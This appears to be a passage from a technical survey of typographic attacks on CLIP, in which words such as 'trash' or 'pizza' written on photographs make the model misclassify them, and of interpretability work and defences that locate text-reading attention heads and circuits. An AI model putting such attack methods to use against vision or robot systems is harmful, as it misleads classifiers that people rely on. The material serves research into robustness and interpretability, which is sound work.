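To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers automated them. A program wrote the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on the CLIP model RN50x4 then classified the results. Without any added text, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if the intended wrong class became the top answer, and photographs that already had that answer before the attack didn't count as successes. These are four of the attacks:

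| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time. In one example, covering parts of a photograph of a Chihuahua with the word "pizza" lowered the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7%. Covering part of an image can make any classifier less accurate, but that alone wouldn't push the answer towards one particular class.

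Three of the four texts in the table, "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, don't name their target. The researchers found them by looking for neurons that respond to both an object and some kind of text. The piggy bank neuron, for example, also responds to "price" and "cheap". The probe learned its classes from photographs and never compared the image with a caption, so the dollar signs must have produced activations similar to those for photographs of piggy banks. This is some evidence that written text and objects share a signal, although a few of the training photographs may have contained dollar signs.

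This attack requires only a pen and paper, and no knowledge of the network's weights. Earlier attacks with printed stickers relied on patterns that a program had optimised against a model.

Goh and colleagues compared these errors with the Stroop effect, which psychologists have known since 1935. In a Stroop test, people see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and ink conflict, as with the word "green" in red ink. CLIP made many mistakes when classifying such pictures by ink colour. Unlike people, who can take longer over a hard case, CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image.

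The comparison is loose because a person in a Stroop test knows to attend to the ink and ignore the word, while CLIP has only the wording of the captions to go by. A caption that mentions green is a reasonable description of a picture of the word "green". CLIP learned from online captions, many of which presumably repeat the text in the picture, so reading that text is often correct, but it is an error when the user wants to know about the object.

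### Does CLIP read letters or meanings?

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether the image encoder connects a written word with what it names. They used only the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. Instead of captions, they gave it pictures of words in plain type on a white background, and matched each photograph with the nearest word picture. If the encoder makes the connection, a photograph of a playground should be closest to the picture of the word "playground".

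This worked for 15.58% of photographs from Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% of photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. With ordinary captions and no elaborate templates, the same model reached 37.25% and 56.72%. The image encoder therefore represents part of what a written word means in a form it also uses for photographs, but this connection is much weaker than the one between photographs and captions.

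A second test covered spelling. The researchers made images of 20,000 nonsense strings, each three to eight random letters long, and used CLIP to match each image against the text encoder's output for all 20,000 strings. CLIP picked the right string 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for 20,000 real English words. Hardly any of the nonsense strings can have appeared in the training data, and they have no meaning that could help, so the image encoder must represent the letters themselves.

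### Separating the two with a projection

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for directions in the joint embedding space that encode spelling and others that encode everything else. They trained a matrix W that maps each of CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors v to a vector Wv with fewer dimensions, and compared images and texts by the cosine similarity of the Wv vectors instead of the original ones. They left CLIP's weights unchanged.

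For training, they overlaid a random word or nonsense string on each ImageNet photograph. This gave them two kinds of pairs. The picture pairs match a photograph, with or without the added text, to its class label, or match the two versions of the photograph to each other. The word pairs match the added text, drawn on its own or on the photograph, to the string it spells, or match the two drawings of it to each other. If L_picture and L_word stand for the contrastive losses on these pairs, the "forget to spell" matrix minimises

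$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{picture}} - L_{\text{word}} + \gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

Because of the minus sign, training favors a matrix that fails to match words. The "learn to spell" matrix is trained with the same formula, but with the first two signs reversed. The final versions of both matrices leave out two of the six kinds of pair. The formula's last term is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix can select directions but can't stretch some and shrink others, so whatever the selected directions contain was already in CLIP.

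The researchers tried spelling matrices of 32 to 512 dimensions, and 64 worked best for matching nonsense strings. The forgetting matrix has 256. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Classify them with text overlaid | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Match a drawn real word to its string | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
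| Match a drawn nonsense string | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |

The 64 dimensions for spelling contain almost no information about objects, and CLIP reads better with them than with all 512. Training penalised object recognition, but that does not fully explain the lack of object information, because a version trained without the penalty, only to match drawn words with their strings, still classified fewer than 1% of photographs correctly. On photographs of real signs and labels, however, accuracy was slightly lower with fewer dimensions. Given a list of 1,000 possible words, CLIP identified 69.43% of the words in these photographs using all 512 dimensions, 67.67% using 128 and 64.56% using 64.

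The "forgetting to spell" projection raised accuracy on photographs with overlaid text from 33.04% to 40.62%, but lowered it on clean photographs from 56.72% to 50.37%. The added text originally reduced CLIP's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and with the projection it reduces it by about 10. Nearly half of that improvement comes from the lower accuracy on clean photographs, so the projection works better as a demonstration than as a defence. On 180 photographs that the researchers took of real objects with written labels attached, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, even though it was trained only on computer-drawn text. That test had only 20 kinds of object and eight misleading labels, which makes it far easier than ImageNet.

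They also used CLIP to steer an image generator, adjusting a picture until CLIP scored it as a good match for a word. With the original vectors, the pictures often showed the object and included its written name. With the spelling matrix, they showed mostly letters. With the forgetting matrix, they still showed the concept but contained hardly any readable words, although some letter-like texture remained.

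### Why both findings can be true

CLIP can connect words with objects and still keep spelling in directions of its own, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an image vector has four entries, for looking like a dog, looking like a pizza, containing the letters "dog" and containing the letters "pizza". The caption "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the caption "pizza" is (0, 1, 0, 1), because a caption has to match both the sight of a thing and its written name. A photograph of a dog with "pizza" written on it might be (1, 0.2, 0, 1). Its dot product is 1 with "dog" and 1.2 with "pizza", so the attack succeeds. If a projection deletes the two spelling entries, the scores become 1 for "dog" and 0.2 for "pizza", so the correct caption scores higher.

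The spelling and picture entries are correlated because signs, packaging and labels often appear next to the thing they name. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest this causes CLIP's confusion. But correlated quantities can lie along different directions, in which case a linear projection can remove one and keep most of the other.

The 0.2 in the example stands for the part of a word's meaning that gets into the picture entries, and the experiments offer some evidence of this. One version of the forgetting matrix was trained only on picture pairs, with no reward for failing at words. It still matched 8.47% of drawn real words to their strings, but only 0.5% of nonsense strings. Since spelling alone rarely produced a match, the real words were probably matched through their meaning, though familiar spellings might also be harder to remove. If meaning was responsible, no projection that deletes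 only the letters can completely undo a typographic attack.

### Heads that carry written text

The projection uses CLIP's final output, so it does not show where in the network the text enters. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the text through five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They overlaid a wrong class name on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the added word.

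The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. Both probes tended to improve after attention layers and get worse after MLPs, so the researchers looked for the source among the attention heads.

To find heads that look at text, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated what share of each head's attention went there:

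$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

Here A_t(x) is the class token's attention to patch t of image x. In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads showed no preference. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after these heads. The highest-scoring head also attended more to the patches of some ordinary photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

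A head can attend to text without passing on any information from it, so the researchers intervened on the attention weights. The class token can also attend to itself, which reduces how much it takes from the patches. Forcing the selected heads to put more weight on the class token made the attacks less effective, and forcing more weight onto the patches made them stronger. An effect in both directions is hard to explain as general damage to the network.

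Their defence removes these heads by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. It tries the heads one at a time, in order of attention score, and keeps each change that raises accuracy on attacked images. It stops once accuracy on clean images has fallen by one percentage point or it has tried ten heads in a row without an improvement. It removed 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models, at most about a tenth of the total.

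As an alternative, the researchers ran a separate text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. The table gives percent accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows how much removing the heads lowers the model's score on a reading test, where it chooses from a short list the word that appears in a photograph.

| Model | Clean images | Attacked | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Loss in reading (points) |
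|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36 | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | 30.50 |
| ViT-L | 79.76 | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | 30.27 |
| ViT-H | 83.74 | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | 12.23 |
| ViT-G | 83.24 | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | 13.70 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06 | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | 20.37 |

Removing the heads improved accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and lowered it on clean images by less than one point. The selection procedure was designed to limit the loss on clean images, so other datasets are a fairer test of that loss. The largest drop on those datasets was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on a set of aircraft types. The large losses in reading support the claim that these heads carry text information, but they also make the defence unsuitable for tasks that require reading.

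Blurring protected all five models better than removing heads did. Blurring requires running a text detector on every image, while removing heads adds no computation once the heads are known, but anyone who only wants robustness has little reason to choose head removal. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence about where text enters the class token.

Results on real attacks varied between two sets of photographs. Hufe and colleagues compared removing the heads with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for the captions and leaves the image encoder unchanged. On 1,000 photographs with misleading sticky notes, removing the heads raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%, while Defense-Prefix raised it to 62.2%. On the 180 photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, removing the heads raised accuracy from 50.6% to 60.6%, while Defense-Prefix raised it to 82.8%.

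The attack also works on a CLIP model specialised for detecting melanoma. Text on pictures of skin lesions lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%. Hufe and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence. They argue that such attacks are infeasible because one can't calculate gradients through the choice of a word. But Goh and colleagues found several of their attacks by trying out class names, which needs no gradients.

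### Connections instead of whole heads

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual connections that carry an attack in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. They tested each path through the residual stream, from one attention head or MLP to a later one, as a separate connection. To do this, they ran the network on an image with added text, but gave the later component the signal that the earlier one produces for the same image without the text. If the attack remained about as strong, they discarded the connection as unnecessary. The remaining connections form a circuit for that attack.

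To defend the model, they calculate for each component in the circuit the average difference v between its output with and without the text. They then subtract that direction from its output h:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\langle h,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\right)v$$

The fraction measures how far h extends along v, the ReLU limits the change to outputs that point towards the text, and α sets the strength of the change. Unlike removing a head, this edit leaves the rest of the component's output unchanged.

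With one large word on the image, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.0% on the attacked images and fell from 57.0% to 55.8% on clean ones. The researchers report results at the intervention strength that reduces successful attacks by 90%, so the drop in attacks is partly true by definition. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative, and it depends on the kind of attack. For attacks with text around the border of the image, clean accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Changing the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have the same effect.

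The researchers first tried 29 attack words, whose success varied widely. A single large "orange" made CLIP answer "orange" for 56.5% of images, while "cat" worked on 6.1% and "projectile" on none. They built circuits for only 13 effective words, so the average success rate of 39.1% overstates the danger from a word picked at random. They also report the defence word by word, so it is unclear how well it would work against a word nobody had prepared for.

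Changes in early layers were enough to weaken the attacks, whereas Hufe and colleagues found text-reading heads only in the second half of the network. These results are compatible because Hufe and colleagues measured when text reaches the class token, and the image tokens may well carry it from patch to patch before then.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that attention scores show where a head attends but not what it represents. They trained a transcoder on the outputs of the attention heads, with separate units for each head, and examined which images activate each unit. Units for objects respond to images that CLIP places close together, while units for text respond to very different scenes that contain similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". One score uses this difference to distinguish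 the two kinds of unit, and a second measures how much the patches with text contribute to each unit. Neither score requires labelled images, but the first depends on CLIP arranging images by what they show, which it doesn't do in a typographic attack.

They then shift the selected heads' attention from the patches to the class token, as Hufe and colleagues did in their causal test. Across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, they report improvements of up to 46.9% and a loss of at most 1% on ordinary images. They also propose a version that intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text, which reduces the loss on ordinary images to nearly zero.

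### Are current encoders still vulnerable?

Larger CLIP models are not reliably safer from text added to images. In experiments by Hufe and colleagues, added text lowered the smallest model's score by 27 points, the second largest's by 37 and the largest's by 23. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on typographic attacks against household robots, reports the same weakness in CLIP's successor, SigLIP. OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, uses SigLIP as its image encoder.

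Protecting the class token may not be enough for models that write about images. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA passes CLIP's image tokens to its language model, so text in an image can affect the answer without going through the class token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) tested a similar intervention inside the image encoders of several recent VLMs. The intervention substantially improved their answers to questions about images with misleading text. At least part of these VLMs' vulnerability to such text therefore lies in their image encoders.

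## Splitting CLIP's output into attention heads and image patches

Removing a few attention heads makes CLIP less sensitive to written words, which suggests that different heads do different jobs. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues had already looked for such jobs by splitting CLIP's image vector into separate contributions from each head and each patch, and comparing these contributions with captions.

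### The image vector as a sum

Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the image vector is a sum of separate terms, each multiplied by the last projection matrix P:

$$M(I)=P[Z^0]_{cls}+\sum_{l}P[\text{Attention}^{l}]_{cls}+\sum_{l}P[\text{MLP}^{l}]_{cls}$$

The attention terms split further. Head h in layer l multiplies the vector of each token i by a fixed matrix W and adds up the results, weighted by the attention α that the class token pays to that token. The attention terms together are thus the sum, over all layers, heads and tokens, of the vectors

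$$c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and a 224 by 224 image gives it 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), which makes 98,688 such vectors. Adding up a head's vectors over all tokens gives that head's contribution, and adding up a patch's vectors over all layers and heads gives that patch's contribution. All of these lie in the joint embedding space, so a researcher can take the dot product of any of them with a caption's vector. The dot products of all the terms add up to the dot product for the whole image. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but this is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect their order.

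Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before the projection, CLIP subtracts the mean μ of the class token's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,x-\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right)$$

Both μ and σ depend on x, so this normalisation isn't linear. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network, record the two values and treat them as constants. They merge the factor in front of x into P and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms of the sum. The network also normalises the input to every layer, but this doesn't affect the sum, which uses only the layers' outputs.

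The sum is exact for any image that has gone through the network, but ablating one of its terms tests only that term's direct effect.

### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation on three OpenCLIP models to find out which terms matter for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Ablating the direct effects of all the MLPs lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in ViT-B/16, 1.7 in ViT-H/14 and about one in ViT-L/14. They then ablated the direct effects of the attention layers, adding one layer at a time from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell drastically. In ViT-L, those four layers have 64 heads in total, and the rest of the analysis concentrates on these heads.

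Some other vision transformers depend less on their last layers than CLIP does. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) ablated the layers of six encoders from last to first. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly dropped to zero. Encoders trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that these ImageNet encoders store useful information redundantly across layers.

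### Describing a head with TextSpan

To describe what a head contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, but it can only choose directions that belong to a text. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images, and encode a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. Keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
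2. For each description, calculate the dot product with every head output. Select the description whose dot products have the highest variance.
3. Subtract from all the head outputs, and from all the other descriptions, the part that lies along the selected description.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's outputs have only two dimensions, and that four images produce the outputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool contains three descriptions:

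| Description | Direction | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 9 | already selected |
| orange | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| round | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

TextSpan selects "red" first. Removing that direction leaves two outputs at (0, 1) and two at (0, −1), and shortens "orange" to (0, 0.6). TextSpan then selects "round" rather than "orange", which initially ranked second, because "red" had already accounted for most of the variation along "orange".

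Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 late heads of ViT-L with a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. For some heads, the top descriptions clearly concern one property:

| Role | Some of the head's top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
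| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Location | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
| Geolocation | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

The counting head's descriptions include both groups of people and written numbers, similar to the mix of pictures and words in multimodal neurons. Another head's descriptions are all of single letters, which fits the finding that some heads carry written text.

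The researchers also searched for similar images using the output of a single head. For a picture with black-and-white objects, searching with a colour head returned other images of black-and-white objects, while searching with a counting head returned images with two objects. These are selected examples, but they don't depend on the descriptions, since the search only compares images with each other.

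### What the descriptions depend on

To check that the descriptions capture what the heads contribute, the researchers replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it may seem, because each head's output can vary in only about 64 directions (ViT-L divides the 1,024 dimensions of its residual stream among 16 heads). Almost any 60 different directions within that space will preserve most of the output. The toy example has the same problem. Without "red" in the pool, TextSpan would select "orange" and then "round", which would still reproduce all four outputs exactly, even though the head's main direction is red.

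At every size from 10 to 60 descriptions per head, the ChatGPT pool gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors. The directions of suitable descriptions therefore match the heads' outputs better than arbitrary directions do. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes needed fewer descriptions per head than the ChatGPT pool to reach a given accuracy, but the two pools did about equally well with 60 per head.

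The pool of descriptions also affects which roles a person can recognise. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for extra examples of certain patterns, such as colours and letters. A colour head can therefore receive five colour descriptions, while a head for a property the pool hardly covers will get a mixed list. A person then names the role by summarising the list that TextSpan produces. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's descriptions fit its assigned label.

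Many heads have no obvious role. The top five descriptions for one head in layer 21 mention a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra, a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right ones, or that the head may make sense only together with others. Roles also overlap. At least four heads in layers 21 and 22 have mainly colour descriptions, so we shouldn't expect removing one of them to remove colour from the output.

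### Removing the location heads

The causal test of the labels used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP often misclassifies the bird when the background doesn't match it, so the usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand from their descriptions and mean-ablated the direct effects of all the location and geolocation heads. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

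| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location and geolocation heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The random control matters because ablating heads can help for reasons unrelated to their labels. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single head from a CLIP model can improve mean recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%. The best random ablation raised ViT-L's accuracy by ten points. On Waterbirds, the location heads beat the best random choice by 15 points in ViT-L, but only by 5 in ViT-B and 6 in ViT-H.

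The result for ViT-H looks much worse than the one for ViT-L, but the ablation reduced the influence of the background in both. This shows in the accuracies for each kind of bird, before and after the ablation:

| Model and bird | Matching background | Wrong background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, waterbirds | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 26.9 → 14.3 |
| ViT-L, landbirds | 94.8 → 94.9 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 47.1 → 22.0 |
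| ViT-H, waterbirds | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 |
| ViT-H, landbirds | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

The difference between backgrounds fell by roughly half in all four rows, and the remaining half presumably comes through other heads. ViT-H also calls too many birds landbirds. It recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, and the ablation made this worse. Worst-group accuracy combines this bias with the effect of the background, so for ViT-H it understates how well the labels identified heads that carry the background.

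Researchers can also find such heads without describing them. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) locates attention heads by their harmful effect on the worst-performing groups, mean-ablates them, and strengthens the directions for the correct classes in other heads. The method requires knowing which images belong to those groups, whereas researchers can use TextSpan's descriptions to identify candidates for removal before measuring any errors.

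### Which patches contribute

Adding up the terms for each patch, instead of each head, shows where in the image a caption's score comes from. The dot product of a patch's total contribution with the caption's vector gives one number per patch, and these numbers form a heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions, which removes whatever all captions have in common. They leave out the class token's contribution because ablating it lowers accuracy by only about one point.

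To test the heatmaps, they applied a threshold and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet images. Earlier methods for explaining a model's output can produce heatmaps too:

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 |
| GradCAM, based on gradients | 70.27 | 44.50 |
| Chefer et al. (2021) | 69.21 | 47.47 |
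| Sum over patches | 75.21 | 54.50 |

The sum does better than raw attention, probably because it includes what a head takes from a patch as well as how much attention the patch receives. A patch can receive a lot of attention and still contribute nothing towards "dog", or even count against it.

Calling these contributions "patches" can be misleading, because earlier attention layers have moved information between tokens by the last four layers, so a token may carry information from elsewhere in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the tokens in such a decomposition are a component's inputs, not pieces of the original image. The segmentation scores suggest that the tokens still mostly represent their own part of the image, at least for the main object in an ImageNet photograph.

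The splits by head and by patch can also be combined. For an image of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description for one geolocation head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most to it showed the tower. This check can expose a misleading label, for example if a supposed shape head got its "triangle" signal from the sky.

### Encoders other than CLIP

Most image encoders have no matching text encoder, so their output can be split into parts, but the parts can't be directly compared with captions. Balasubramanian and colleagues worked on both the splitting and the comparison. Their first program, RepDecompose, follows the calculation backwards from the output and splits it at every linear operation until it reaches a non-linear one. It can therefore decompose designs such as Swin and MaxViT, which use more complicated forms of attention.

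Their second program, CompAlign, learns a linear map f_i for each component i that carries its contribution c_i into CLIP's joint embedding space. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i^{\top}f_i-I\|$$

where z_CLIP is CLIP's vector for the same image. The first term makes the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. A map that could stretch some directions and shrink others might turn a component that mainly represents shape into one that seems to represent texture.

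The researchers tested the translation on DeiT, an encoder trained to classify ImageNet images. DeiT has its own direction for each ImageNet class, so TextSpan can describe its components without CLIP. For each component, they compared the ten classes TextSpan chose using DeiT's own directions with the ten it chose after CompAlign. On average, 18.5% matched exactly, compared with 8% when a single map was used for all components. Some of the classes that didn't match were close, but text descriptions of these encoders are less reliable than those of CLIP's own heads.

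Balasubramanian and colleagues also found no one-to-one match between components and properties. Many components encoded the same property, and in Swin and MaxViT, single components responded only weakly but could represent a property well together. They therefore score every pair of component and property instead of giving each head one label. To score a component for "pattern", they take texts such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern" and measure how closely the component's output correlates with the whole image vector along the directions of those texts.

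They used these scores to select the ten components in each encoder most specific to location, then mean-ablated those components on a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six encoders, including from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP ViT-B/16, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2. But CLIP's accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report random ablations for comparison, though the ViT-L result shows why they would be useful.

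Attention heads may specialise in similar ways in models that generate text. *Head Pursuit* (2025) measured how much of each head's variation on image tokens a small set of directions explains, and used this measure to select 16 or 32 heads in LLaVA's language model. Intervening on these heads disrupted image classification. The study used random heads from the same layers as a control.

### Reading heads from their weights

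TextSpan describes how a head's output varies over a particular set of images. If the images contain few examples of a concept, the head may seem unrelated to it. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing the head's weights, using a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads).

SITH starts from the matrix W, which determines what a head passes on from a token it attends to. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, turns its effect on a token z into a sum:

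$$\text{output}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,\langle u_i,z\rangle\,v_i$$

For each pair of directions u_i and v_i, the head measures how far the token extends along u_i, multiplies the result by the strength σ_i and writes it along v_i. The last four layers of ViT-L have 4,096 such pairs, so SITH can describe parts of a head, while TextSpan describes the whole head.

SITH describes a direction in words by approximating it as a sum, with positive weights, of a few text vectors for concepts from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts. An algorithm called COMP selects the concepts one at a time, favouring those that account for what is still missing from the approximation and giving a bonus to those similar to concepts already selected. Without the bonus, the approximation is closer but the list of concepts is less coherent. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to rate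 coherence, and COMP scored well, though this is partly inevitable because the bonus favours similar concepts.

COMP described the three strongest writing directions in one colour head with shades of red, purple and blue. A head that TextSpan had associated with letters had directions for individual letters, and the location head was again associated with locations. The two methods use different evidence, a head's weights and its outputs, so their agreement supports these labels. However, both rely on CLIP's text encoder and could share its errors. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and COMP allows only positive amounts of each concept, so a description covers only one end of a direction and the opposite end could mean something else.

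Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, which is nearly true. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the joint space, and SITH corrects for this with the average vector of a large image collection. The projection into that space is also only approximate for earlier layers, because it was trained on the last layer's output. Researchers can learn from the weights what a head can write, but not how often or how strongly it does so, which depends on the images.

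For Waterbirds, a language model rated how closely each of the 4,096 descriptions was related to background or location, and the researchers set σ_i to zero for those with a score of at least 3 out of 5. This edit changes the network's weights, so unlike the ablation of direct effects, it also changes what later layers receive. The results are in percent:

| Intervention on ViT-L | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
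|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| TextSpan's location heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| SITH's location directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing directions worked slightly better than removing whole heads. But the comparison set TextSpan's heads to zero, because calculating their average output would require images. Gandelsman and colleagues had instead replaced heads with their average output (mean-ablation) and reached 72.9% accuracy in the worst group and 84.2% overall, both better than SITH. SITH's advantage on this task is that it needs no example images.

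Other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to remove violent and sexual content, and measured how often CLIP ranked the safe counterpart of an unsafe query in its top ten results. This rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. Editing a direction may therefore have little effect even when its description is coherent. The unsafe content may reach the output through components that SITH doesn't analyse, such as the MLPs.

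## Measuring what a CLIP neuron contributes to the output

CLIP's vision transformer has far more MLP neurons than attention heads. Splitting the output into contributions from heads and patches explains little about these neurons, because they hardly affect the output directly. Gandelsman and colleagues followed the neurons' signals through the attention heads of later layers to find out what they contribute.

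### Why removing a neuron changes so little

A neuron always writes to the residual stream in the same direction. If neuron n in layer l has activation p on token i, it adds to that token the vector

$$e_i^{l,n}(I)=p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$$

where w is a column of the MLP's output matrix and doesn't depend on the image. Only the class token reaches the output, so the neuron's direct effect is Pe₀, its contribution to the class token multiplied by the last projection matrix. In CLIP, the direct effects of the MLPs are close to constant. They add nearly the same vector for a picture of a dog as for a picture of a bus, so they can't help to tell the two apart.

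An alternative is to ablate the neuron, run the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes. Gandelsman and colleagues call this change the indirect effect. It is also small, which they attribute to other neurons that encode the same concept and make up for the missing one.

Researchers first described this self-repair in language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 32-layer model and found that later layers changed their contributions, which partly restored the output. When they ablated layer 23, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure it. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the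 other 0.3.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensating parts are counterweights that are always present, so "repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. If a later layer normally cancels part of a signal, removing the signal also removes the cancellation, and the effect looks smaller than expected. With either repair or counterweights, a component's importance depends on what else is still in the network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this by removing a set of components and then looking for others that have become important as a result. Its experiments are on language models, but a similar search in CLIP could identify neurons that stand in for one another.

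### Following a neuron through later attention

The second-order effect is what a neuron adds to the output by way of the attention heads in later layers. The neuron's contribution is part of each token's vector, so one can follow it through the same calculation that splits a head's output by token, with the attention weights α and the head's fixed matrix W (the value-output matrix):

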